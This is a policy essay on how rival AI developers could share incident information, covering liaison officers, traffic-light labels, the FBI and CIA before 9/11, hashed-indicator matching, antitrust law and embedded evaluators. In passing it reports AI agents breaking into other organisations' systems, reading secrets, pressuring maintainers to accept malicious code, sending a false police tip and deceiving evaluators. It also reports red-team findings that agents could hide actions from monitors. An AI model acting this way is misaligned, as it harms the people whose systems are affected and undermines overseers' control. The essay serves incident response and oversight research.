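A liaison officer needs permission to ask an engineer to check an odd hostname. If the hostname came from a rival's logs, the rival may fear that it reveals something about an unreleased model. If the officer has to consult a lawyer about every hostname, working through the officer will be little faster than sending an email. Two companies can avoid most of this delay by agreeing in advance what the officer may see and what they may send home.

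### What responders need and what competitors want

| Kind of information | Value to responders | Value to a competitor | Does a rival's liaison officer need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators, such as hostnames, account names and stolen credentials | Very high in the first hours | Usually low | Yes, at once |
| Software vulnerabilities | High for anyone who runs the software | Low, but dangerous in an attacker's hands | Yes, if the officer's company runs the software |
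| Model behaviour | High when it helps predict what agents will do next | Moderate, because it reveals strengths and weaknesses | A description of actions, but rarely full transcripts |
| Training methods | Low at first, higher once companies look for the cause | High | Not during the response |
| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Almost none | Very high | No |
| Release plans | Almost none | High | No |

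The most urgent information is usually the least useful to a competitor. Even some indicators are exceptions, since a rival who sees a server called "cyber-rl-04" can tell that somebody is training a model to hack. Companies can prevent this by giving their servers meaningless names.

The main danger in sharing an unfixed vulnerability is a leak to attackers, which becomes more likely with every extra person who knows about it. The officer should first hear which software to disconnect, and get the technical details only if the home company needs them to protect itself.

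Information about model behaviour is the hardest to handle. A rival whose systems are under attack needs to know, for example, that the attacking agents reuse leaked passwords or leave notes for one another. A list of the agents' actions is usually enough for this, without thousands of pages of the model's reasoning that the rival could study for ideas or use to train its own model.

Withholding training methods carries a real risk, because a rival that trains its models similarly may be about to have the same accident. But the companies can usually wait to discuss those methods until both have contained the incident, and they could do so through an independent evaluator or a government institute. Release plans can nearly always stay secret, and competition law gives rivals another reason not to discuss them. If somebody steals a model's weights, other companies need a way to recognise the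 stolen file, but they don't need a copy of it.

### Who decides how far a message may travel

Under originator control, the organisation that supplied a piece of information decides whether the recipient may pass it on. American intelligence agencies have a formal version, set out in *Application of Dissemination Controls* by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees them. A recipient may share information marked as originator-controlled within its own organisation and with a few related offices, but needs the originator's permission before sending it further or taking any investigative, operational or legal action on it.

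AI companies should not copy the restriction on action, because it would require a model host that learned of a stolen password to ask the developer before cancelling it.

The time limits are also too long for a computer intrusion. Originators normally have three days to answer a request or explain why they need longer, and 24 hours if the request is urgent. In July, OpenAI's agents read hundreds of secrets in less than six hours. Pre-approval, which ODNI also provides for, would suit AI companies better because the originator names further recipients or permitted uses before anyone asks. A developer could agree in advance that recipients may use its information to cancel credentials, search logs and warn affected customers.

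An intelligence agency that refuses a request must give written reasons, and the recipient can appeal to the Director of National Intelligence. Rival companies would need a default instead, such as letting the recipient warn a victim if the originator hasn't replied within an hour. They should also expect people to overuse the marking. Too many National Security Agency reports carried it, often against the rules, according to an internal agency article in The Intercept's *Snowden Archive*.

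Cybersecurity teams have a simpler system, the Traffic Light Protocol. A British government body created it in 1999, according to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, now maintains it. Under FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, the sender puts one of four labels on a message, and anyone who wants to share it more widely than the label allows must get the sender's explicit permission. The examples in the table are invented.

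| Label | Who may receive the information | Example from an AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who received it, such as the people at a meeting | The developer suspects that an employee helped the intruder |
| AMBER | The recipient's organisation and its clients, where they need to know | A stolen key and the account it opens |
| GREEN | The wider community, but not through public channels | A trick that agents use to get round a common type of filter |
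| CLEAR | Anyone | Advice published after the companies have fixed the flaw |

A stricter form of AMBER, written AMBER+STRICT, excludes the clients.

The labels don't fit embedded staff perfectly. A liaison officer who hears something marked RED can't tell anyone at their own company, not even the engineer who could act on it. AMBER is difficult to apply to a secondee, because FIRST defines an organisation by formal membership and common policies, and a secondee may have to follow the policies of two companies. The agreement should therefore specify which company each embedded person belongs to when a message is marked AMBER.

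The labels also control where information goes much more than how people use it. An engineer at a rival company could read an AMBER message about an agent's behaviour and borrow an idea from it without forwarding the message. Senders may add their own restrictions, such as "for incident response only". But the protocol was not designed to handle licensing terms, so a company that wants to enforce such a restriction should also have a confidentiality agreement.

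### Rewriting a message for a rival

Suppose that an agent run by developer A breaks into a test server at developer B, a rival. A's engineers write to their own colleagues:

> An agent in run Heron-7 got into B's test server at 02:10 UTC with a key from a public repository. Heron-7 is our candidate for the May release. Last week we doubled the reward for finishing long tasks and cut the penalty for using outside tools. Since then, agents have searched for keys whenever they got stuck. This one connected from heron-rl-cyber-04 and read about 300 files. We killed it at 03:40.

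A's liaison officer could give B this version:

> This notice is TLP:AMBER+STRICT and is for incident response only, not for research or product work. An AI agent under our control entered your server test-17 without permission between 02:10 and 03:40 UTC on 9 February. It connected from 203.0.113.24 using the access key ending 7Q2F, which it found in a public code repository. It read about 300 files, and we have found no sign that it changed any. We have stopped this agent but have not finished checking whether others reached you, and they may try other leaked keys. We ask that you cancel the key, search your logs since 1 February for 203.0.113.24, and keep those logs. You may give the IP address and times to affected customers and the police. We have left out details of the model and its training. Our incident lead will answer your call at any hour and will send an update by 09:00.

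The second message omits the run's name, the release date and both changes to the training. It replaces the revealing hostname with the internet address that B would see in its own logs. B can protect itself if it knows that the agents search for keys, even without the explanation that A's engineers have.

B still learns from the warning that agents at A, its competitor, look for leaked keys, and it may guess their task from the files they read. A could hide this only by making the warning much less useful.

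Intelligence agencies similarly separate the substance of a report from the sources and methods behind it, sometimes with a "tearline" that marks the part that can be shared more widely. Recipients need to know when a sender has removed something, or they may mistake the edited version for the full record, as FBI staff did before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

### The FBI staff inside the CIA's Bin Laden unit

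In January 2000, four FBI employees were working in the CIA unit that tracked Osama bin Laden. They could read the CIA's internal messages at their desks, but a fact the FBI badly needed took more than 19 months to reach it. The main account is the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2004). Its fifth chapter, *Two September 11 Hijackers*, uses invented first names for the staff involved.

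Intercepted communications had revealed that several suspected al-Qaeda members were about to travel to Malaysia. One of them, Khalid al-Mihdhar, reached Kuala Lumpur on 5 January. The CIA obtained a copy of his passport, which contained a multiple-entry US visa.

"Dwight", an FBI agent in the unit, read about the visa within hours. At around 9:30 a.m. he began drafting a formal notice to FBI headquarters and the bureau's New York office. He included the visa and Mihdhar's stated destination, New York. CBS News dates the draft to 5 January. At about 4 p.m. "Michelle", a CIA officer, added a note to hold off "for now", on the instructions of "John", one of the unit's two deputy chiefs. About three hours later, she told CIA stations that Mihdhar's travel documents had gone to the FBI. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had sent them.

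Eight days after writing the draft, Dwight emailed John: "Is this a no go or should I remake it in some way." The investigators found no reply. In mid-February Dwight asked a contractor to delete some of his old drafts but keep this one, which the CIA never sent.

The CIA also had an employee at FBI headquarters, "James", who had opened the draft. On 5 and 6 January he briefed two FBI supervisors on Mihdhar's movements. He then recorded exactly what he had told them in case the FBI later complained, and the visa does not appear in that record.

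On 15 January, Mihdhar and another future hijacker, Nawaf al-Hazmi, arrived in Los Angeles. They moved to San Diego about two weeks later, according to the 9/11 Commission's *The Attack Looms*. They lived there under their own names, and the local telephone directory listed Hazmi. The CIA learned of Hazmi's flight in March 2000 but did not tell the FBI, which discovered only in late August 2001 that the two men had entered the country. The FBI was still looking for Mihdhar on 11 September, when he, Hazmi and three others hijacked the plane that hit the Pentagon.

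The notice might not have prevented the attacks. The Inspector General found no sign that any agency had specific intelligence about the plot, and the FBI did not treat its search as urgent even in August 2001. But with the notice, the FBI would have had 20 months to look for Mihdhar instead of less than three weeks.

The FBI staff were not allowed to pass on the CIA's information without permission, even by telephone. Dwight followed the correct procedure, but one instruction from a supervisor stopped him. The investigators never learned why, because everyone involved said they remembered nothing about the draft.

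But the lack of authority to release information is only part of the explanation. "Eric", the unit's other deputy chief, came from the FBI and had authority to release such notices. He opened Dwight's draft two hours after Dwight began it, but later said he didn't recall it. He left the unit that month, and his post stayed empty until July. The CIA also didn't generally block these notices. Between July 1999 and the attacks, the unit sent more than 1,000, most of them to the FBI, and FBI staff in the unit drafted over 150.

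Authority to release a notice helps only if the person who has it sees using it as part of the job. None of the FBI staff at the CIA had clearly defined duties. One thought of himself as the "eyes and ears" of the FBI's New York office, while another worked as an ordinary CIA desk officer. They told the investigators that searching CIA messages for items of interest to the FBI was not their function, and that they would have been less effective if colleagues had seen them as moles. Yet some CIA employees assumed that at least one of them was there to search the messages for the FBI.

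The same confusion arose in New York, where a CIA employee left printouts in a secure room for FBI agents to read. The agents expected him to tell them when something important arrived. Other FBI staff relied on the edited reports that the CIA sends to other agencies, believing they were complete. But one important identification of a suspect from a photograph appeared only in the CIA's internal messages.

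The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General recommended that the FBI and CIA agree in writing on the duties of embedded staff. It also said someone who oversees their daily work should evaluate them, because the FBI had been judging them by the duties of their old jobs. It recommended that FBI employees who deal with another agency learn how that agency reports information. It also said the FBI should tell its staff when to write down what they hear in informal briefings, because James's briefings had left no record that other FBI employees could search.

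The Inspector General had no authority over the CIA, and these recommendations don't deal with the hold itself. AI companies would need a rule for that. A hold on a warning could, for instance, expire after two hours unless a named executive renews it in writing with a reason. Under that rule, Dwight's notice would have gone out when nobody answered him. The host may occasionally have a good reason for delay, such as an intruder reading the recipient's email, and an executive could then renew the hold.

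### Controls on the person

A company will probably show an embedded person more if it can limit what that person takes away, but each limit makes the person less useful.

The host can give the officer a laptop that works only on its own network, and ban other devices from the incident room. This makes files harder to copy, but the officer then has to leave the room to check a hostname against the home company's logs. Separation can be too strict. Before the 2001 attacks, for example, FBI agents in New York could not handle the most sensitive intelligence at their desks, and one squad of up to 25 people shared a single secure telephone. Letting the officer send only indicators out of the room, on a short approved form, would keep most of the protection and take much less time.

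Access logs, which record who opened which file and when, are easier to keep by comparison and can be very useful afterwards. The Inspector General's staff found Dwight's draft, which nobody had disclosed to them, in February 2004 only because they were reading a list of CIA documents that FBI employees had opened. But the logs don't prove that anyone took in what they opened, and the FBI staff said they often skimmed. An officer who knows that a rival is logging every file they open may also open fewer and miss an important one. The host could reduce that worry by promising to examine the log only after a suspected leak or an incident.

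Neither control affects what the officer remembers. The host can therefore ask the officer's employer to keep the officer off certain projects, such as training a competing model, for perhaps six months afterwards. This makes good officers harder to find, because the engineers who best understand the logs may not want to give up their normal work for that long. The host would also struggle to check whether the employer had kept its promise.

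The length of the restriction should depend on what the officer saw. An officer who handled only hostnames and stolen keys needs no restriction, but one who sat with researchers as they worked out why a model misbehaved may need a long one. Choosing officers from the security team would avoid much of the problem, since security staff don't normally train models.

### Comparing hashed indicators

Two companies could do part of the matching without sending anyone, by hashing their lists of suspicious hostnames, accounts and credentials and exchanging the results. A hash is a fixed-length fingerprint of a piece of data. The same input always gives the same hash, but the hash by itself doesn't reveal the input. If a hash appears on both lists, both companies have almost certainly seen the same value. They first have to agree on how to write each value, because capitalising a single letter changes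 the hash completely.

Hashing gives much less protection when the values are easy to guess. As staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explain, anyone can hash plausible inputs until one matches. There are about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, so a computer making a billion guesses a second would try them all in about four seconds. Email addresses and server names such as "build-03" are vulnerable too. A long, randomly generated access key is safe, because trying every possibility at that speed would take far longer than the age of the universe.

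Adding a secret random value (a salt) to data before hashing it can stop outsiders from guessing the data. But in a comment under his FTC (2012) post on hashing, the computer scientist Ed Felten pointed out that this works only if the guesser doesn't know the salt. Two companies must use the same salt to get comparable hashes, so each could still guess the other's values.

Private set intersection largely solves this problem. *Privacy-Friendly Collaboration for Cyber Threat Mitigation* (2014) describes a two-party version in which one party learns which values are on both lists, and the other learns only the length of the first party's list. A stricter version reveals only the number of matches, which two wary rivals could use to decide whether a fuller exchange is worthwhile.

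One way to do this is to replace the shared salt with a key that only one company holds. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) describes the central step, which two companies could use as follows. Company A disguises each hashed value with a random number and sends it to company B. B applies its secret key to the disguised value, without being able to read the original, and returns the result. A removes the disguise, which leaves the value locked with only B's key. B also sends its own list, locked with the same key, and A looks for matches.

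Small numbers show why this works. Each result below is the remainder after division by 23.

- A's hashed hostname is 4 and its random number is 5. A sends 4⁵, which leaves 12.
- B's key is 3. B returns 12³, which leaves 3.
- A removes its disguise by calculating 3⁹, which leaves 18.
- If B has the same hostname, it calculates 4³ directly and also gets 18.

Raising to the power of 9 undoes raising to the power of 5 here because the remainders of the powers of 4 repeat every 11 steps. 5 × 9 is 45, so 4⁴⁵ leaves the same remainder as 4. Real systems use numbers so large that neither company can find the other's secret by trial and error.

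A can no longer test guesses by itself, because each one needs B's key. It could still add guesses to its list, and Arpaci and colleagues warn that planted values can reveal targeted information. B would notice a list of four billion addresses, but it probably wouldn't notice if A added ten well-chosen addresses to its list.

Arpaci and colleagues also developed a version for many organisations, which reveals an address only if it appears on at least a chosen number of lists. Each organisation turns an address into a point on a hidden curve, and a central collector can recognise the curve only when it has enough points. They tested this on a week of network logs from 54 Canadian institutions, with the threshold set at three. On average, 33 institutions took part in each hourly comparison, and the collector needed 170 seconds to find the matches, with the slowest run taking 438 seconds.

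That is quick enough for incident response, although the researchers used a server with 80 processor cores. By default, participants also disclose how long their lists are, which could hint at the size of an incident. The security proof assumes that everybody follows the protocol, but rivals might not.

AI companies would need to reveal values that only two of them had seen, because a threshold of three could have missed the link between OpenAI and Hugging Face in July. The companies would also have to submit their own server names routinely, as well as values that already look suspicious. The comparison could then find a match even if neither company suspected the other was involved.

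Someone still has to interpret a match between hashed values, so the companies should decide in advance whom to alert and what each company must then disclose in plain text, such as when it saw the value and which account was involved. Much of what a liaison officer might notice, such as a change in how agents behave, has no exact value to hash.

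## How competition law limits exchanges between rival companies

If a developer tells a rival's liaison officer when its next model will come out, both companies could face legal trouble. Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, restricts agreements between rivals to compete less, even when the rivals are working on safety. The main US rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade".

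*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that courts apply the rule in two ways. They usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal *per se*, so the companies can't defend them by citing good intentions or useful results. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

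Sharing information is unlawful when it helps carry out a forbidden agreement, or when companies agree to an exchange that harms competition more than it helps. The riskiest information to share is future prices, product strategies and details of particular customers. Two companies that exchange liaison officers have signed a contract about sharing information, so a plaintiff could at least show that an agreement exists. There would be no agreement if a company merely changed its plans after reading a rival's press release.

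The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring cases. Private plaintiffs can normally claim three times their losses.

### Three things a liaison officer might pass on

Suppose developer A posts an officer to a rival, developer B, and the officer sends A a hostname and a stolen key from B's logs. A needs both to protect itself, and neither reveals B's prices or plans. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a briefing for companies, the Justice Department and the FTC said in a 2014 statement that properly designed exchanges of technical threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The briefing also advises companies to check whether an arrangement excludes anyone. If the three largest developers warned one another about stolen keys but refused to warn a smaller rival, the rival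 might have a complaint even though every message was harmless.

A release date is riskier. An engineer at B might tell the officer in April that nobody can look at the logs until the new model ships on 12 May. If A knows the date, it may feel less pressure to finish its own model or cut its prices. One careless remark is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, but if A later moves its own launch to June, a plaintiff will want to know what the officer heard. The officer should tell A's antitrust lawyer that an engineer mentioned a launch date, but should not give the date to the lawyer or anyone at A.

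The officer may also work out B's launch date without being told. Felstead notes that access to unreleased models can let a competitor infer sensitive information, which is another reason to seat the officer with the security team. If A knows of a flaw that B should fix before launch, A can tell B without asking for the date.

Relaying a proposal to delay a model carries by far the most legal risk of the three. Suppose B's head of research tells the officer that B will hold its model back until September if A does the same. An agreement on those terms would restrict output, and courts ordinarily hold such agreements unlawful without weighing the reasons for them. A court might hesitate to do so because judges have little experience of AI safety pauses, but relying on that would be risky.

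If A accepts, its officer has helped to make the agreement. If A refuses, section 1 probably doesn't apply, though the FTC can still act against "unfair methods of competition". A could get into trouble even if it ignores the offer and then delays its model for its own reasons. Courts don't treat rivals as conspirators just because they behave alike, but an offer followed by two delays looks a lot like an acceptance. The officer should therefore refuse to carry the message and report it to A's lawyers, who can reject it in writing.

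An emergency stop is different because its aim is to end an attack, though B might lose a little output when it pauses a workload that may be attacking A's servers. A written promise to pause such workloads is easier to defend if it specifies the evidence that triggers a pause, ends the pause once B has checked the workload, and does not restrict releases. A promise that also froze A's similar models whenever B had an incident would be much closer to a joint slowdown.

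Felstead compares four kinds of coordinated pause that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023. In each, a developer stops work on a model that fails tests for dangerous capabilities, and other developers stop work on similar models.

| Kind of pause | How it works | Antitrust risk, in Felstead's view |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
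| Contract between developers | Each promises the others to pause when any of their models fails | Considerable; a court could find it illegal *per se* |
| Shared auditor | Each signs separately with the same auditor and pauses when the auditor reports a failure | Still resembles a joint restriction, but independent, objective tests would help the defence |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulator orders the pause | None |

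### Felstead's proposed reforms

Felstead thinks that most safety cooperation, including joint testing and the sharing of incident reports, would probably survive a legal challenge, but he worries that companies won't risk one. He has little direct evidence of this, mainly statements from Anthropic asking for clearer rules. In a shorter article, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have limited their 2025 tests of each other's models to released ones because they feared scrutiny. They also had an obvious commercial reason to keep unreleased models from each other.

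One of Felstead's proposals is to widen the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The Act already guarantees that courts will judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and lets the partners limit damages to actual losses. It covers the testing of models and the exchange of research information, so a joint investigation into why an agent misbehaved might qualify. Because the guarantee applies to people making or carrying out a contract, the companies should put their arrangement in writing. The Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so Felstead would amend it to allow safety pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review.

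Felstead also wants the federal agencies to reinstate their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The Justice Department and the FTC issued these in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024, saying they relied on outdated policy statements and no longer reflected current law. They included "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would presume lawful, such as those between companies with a combined market share of 20% or less. The largest AI developers would probably have been too big to benefit, so Felstead proposes a new safe harbour for AI safety research. He was still calling for new guidelines in March 2026, and by that autumn the Justice Department was considering updated guidance, according to Mondaq.

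Companies can already ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan. The department may say that it doesn't intend to sue, say that it will, or decline to say either way. Two developers could submit a liaison agreement before the first officer starts work, though a favourable answer would only describe the department's present intentions.

Neither guidelines nor review letters bind private plaintiffs, so Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution. He supports a draft from the Law Reform Institute that would exempt exchanges of information or assistance meant to prevent, investigate or mitigate a "frontier model risk". The draft is based on an existing exemption for cybersecurity.

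### What the 2015 cybersecurity law would cover

Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, private organisations don't violate antitrust law when they exchange threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes, or when they help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat. The information or help must concern a threat to an information system or the data on it.

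Felstead described the exemption as already in place in March 2026. Companies should confirm it is still in force before relying on it. Without it, they would be left with ordinary antitrust law and the agencies' 2014 statement, which would probably still allow them to share hostnames and stolen keys.

The wording Felstead quotes defines the exemption by what is threatened, so a break-in by an AI agent should qualify just as a criminal's would. The exemption would probably have covered two rival developers comparing indicators after an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It would probably also cover a warning that agents were pressing software maintainers to accept malicious code, as one agent did during the British test in July.

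Other misbehaviour fits the Act less well. An Anthropic model that sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police didn't obviously threaten anybody's computers, and neither does a model that deceives its evaluators or explains how to make a pathogen. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the Act already covers relevant safety research, but would still prefer an express exemption for AI. A liaison officer could reasonably treat information about a stolen password as covered, but ask a lawyer before sharing an account of how a model learned to lie.

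### The dispute over an exemption in 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to *4 Paths to AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Three days later Chris Lehane said OpenAI needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He compared the work to airlines' cooperation on safety, NDTV Profit reported.

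Amodei and Lehane disagree less than it seems, because they were discussing different kinds of cooperation. Amodei's request covered a joint slowdown, which a court could treat as a restriction on output, whereas Lehane was talking about safety work. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, supports Amodei insofar as it finds existing protections for a joint slowdown only partial. Miller, a lawyer at another firm, thinks companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests.

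Supporters of a waiver argue that a company that slows down alone may lose to one that doesn't. Critics suspect that the companies want protection from competition. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests and called them "moat digging", meaning they would keep challengers out. He had voted against withdrawing the 2000 guidelines, so he objects to an exemption more than to guidance. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Some smaller technology companies share the concern, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

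Other officials think existing law is enough. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it.

Accounts of the request also differ. PYMNTS describes Amodei's waiver as narrow, but Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Someone who opposes the broad exemption might not object to a waiver for incident warnings.

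By 20 September, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they built the complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver. Public support for a similar idea doesn't prove an agreement. If rivals exchange liaison officers, plaintiffs in a case like this will probably ask for the officers' journals. A journal that records exactly what an officer passed on could greatly help an innocent company.

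Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrower exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. This would fill some of the gaps in the 2015 Act. As reported, the exemption covers only information sharing, so it wouldn't allow the joint limits Amodei asked for.

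It is unclear whether the proposal will become law. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* relays a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed person, that lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, wrote on 17 September that senators "had secured" an exemption earlier in the year, but this does not establish whether it was still in the bill.

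Congress was still negotiating the final bill in late November, according to *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (Huber, 2026). Kasanmascheff reported in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that lawmakers hoped to pass it by the end of the year. If the final text leaves the exemption out, its supporters will probably have to try again in the new Congress in January. Until the exemption passes, companies should write their liaison agreements as if it didn't exist.

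### Promises not to hire each other's officers

Two companies could promise not to hire each other's liaison officers, so that no officer is lenient with the host company in the hope of a job there. But AI developers compete for engineers as well as customers. Felstead cites a report that Meta hired one engineer from Apple with a pay package of more than $200 million. A no-hire promise removes a possible employer, which can hold down the pay of people who never agreed to it.

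The withdrawn guidelines contain a sensible test, under which the agencies said they would apply the rule of reason to a restriction reasonably related to a genuine collaboration and reasonably necessary to achieve its benefits. A promise that neither company will hire any of the other's technical staff for two years would almost certainly fail this test, since most of those people have nothing to do with incident response.

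A narrower clause might bar the host from offering an officer a job during the posting or for three months afterwards, unless the sending company agrees. It would cover about five people if the post were staffed around the clock. Each officer should see the clause before accepting the posting.

Even that no-hire clause may not be necessary if something milder would work. The companies could require an officer who starts discussing a job with the host to tell the sending company within a day and hand over the post. The officer would still be free to move, but the rule wouldn't cover someone who is only hoping for an offer. The sending company could also pay officers a bonus for completing a posting, which it can do without any agreement with a rival. It would be reasonable to try both first.

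If the companies add a non-solicitation clause, their recruiters need a list of the officers it covers, or a routine email could breach it. The list should contain only those names, because a recruiter who isn't sure who is covered may stop contacting anyone at the other company.

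## Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Rival AI developers have not announced any exchange of liaison officers. The closest existing practice is that Anthropic and OpenAI let outside assessors work in their offices, because both companies have had to decide what an outsider may see and repeat. These embedded evaluators examine the host company, whereas a liaison officer connects two organisations. Their findings go to the company and sometimes to the public, but warning other companies is not normally part of their job.

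### Anthropic's pledge and the Accenture agreement

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei promised that independent observers would evaluate Anthropic's most powerful models from inside the company. Later that month, Anthropic named its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. The work includes testing safeguards, checking that models behave as intended, and red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave).

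Anthropic promised the evaluators access "comparable to an employee's", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. They would watch models during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and talk directly to staff. Anthropic also expects evaluators to verify that it keeps its safety commitments and to report incidents. With this access, an evaluator could find out whether anyone acted on an alert, which testing a finished model cannot reveal.

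Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, AFP reported. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The deal isn't exclusive. Anthropic planned to add other evaluators and said Accenture would work with other AI developers in similar roles, so Accenture could eventually have staff inside several competing developers.

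Anthropic said the details were "still being worked out". It also acknowledged that nobody had settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic's most detailed arrangement is with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews companies' risk assessments. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* set out the terms on 15 October. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (a model's internal design).

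Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed.

This is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in this tier, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. Anthropic said in October that its partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights, so Accenture probably didn't yet have the access Anthropic had described in September.

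Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. This is a helpful starting point for handling an urgent problem, because an engineer who notices something odd can tell METR unless it falls into an excluded category.

METR had worked at Anthropic before October. In an exercise METR reported in March, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's list of publications. Tom's Guide reports that METR is also investigating the incidents in which Claude models left test environments and entered other organisations' systems.

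### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI began with two smaller exercises. In the first, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the July intrusion. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, although OpenAI had originally allowed them only two, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Six days gave them at most 18 working days between them, and they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

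From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each also sent one researcher to attack OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and that the researchers used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. One flaw they found could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the researchers could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this.

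The longer assessments started with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The four are METR, Transluce, Apollo Research, which evaluates models for safety risks, and Goodfire, which builds tools for analysing what happens inside a model. The table also draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and on statements by OpenAI and Apollo that the AI newsletter thezvi reproduced.

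| Assessor | What it examines | Extent | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, relevant researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | One run; a second assessment awaits agreement on its scope | Saved versions of the model, samples of its activity and monitoring records from that run |
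| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, relevant researchers |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | A continuing collaboration | Internal models and systems |

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce will also publish findings, but thezvi notes that it cannot share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish some of what it learns.

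Apollo may publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation") or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitoring tool was off for a weekend, Apollo might be able to establish this from a gap in the logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

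The rule protects OpenAI from having a careless or mistaken remark published as fact, and it lets Apollo tell readers that something is missing. It suits a report that takes months to write, but Apollo would have needed a much quicker procedure if the engineer had instead mentioned a stolen password.

### Arguments about independence and access

On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. They said that, at a minimum, an evaluating organisation should not be owned or governed by a frontier AI company, have other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings.

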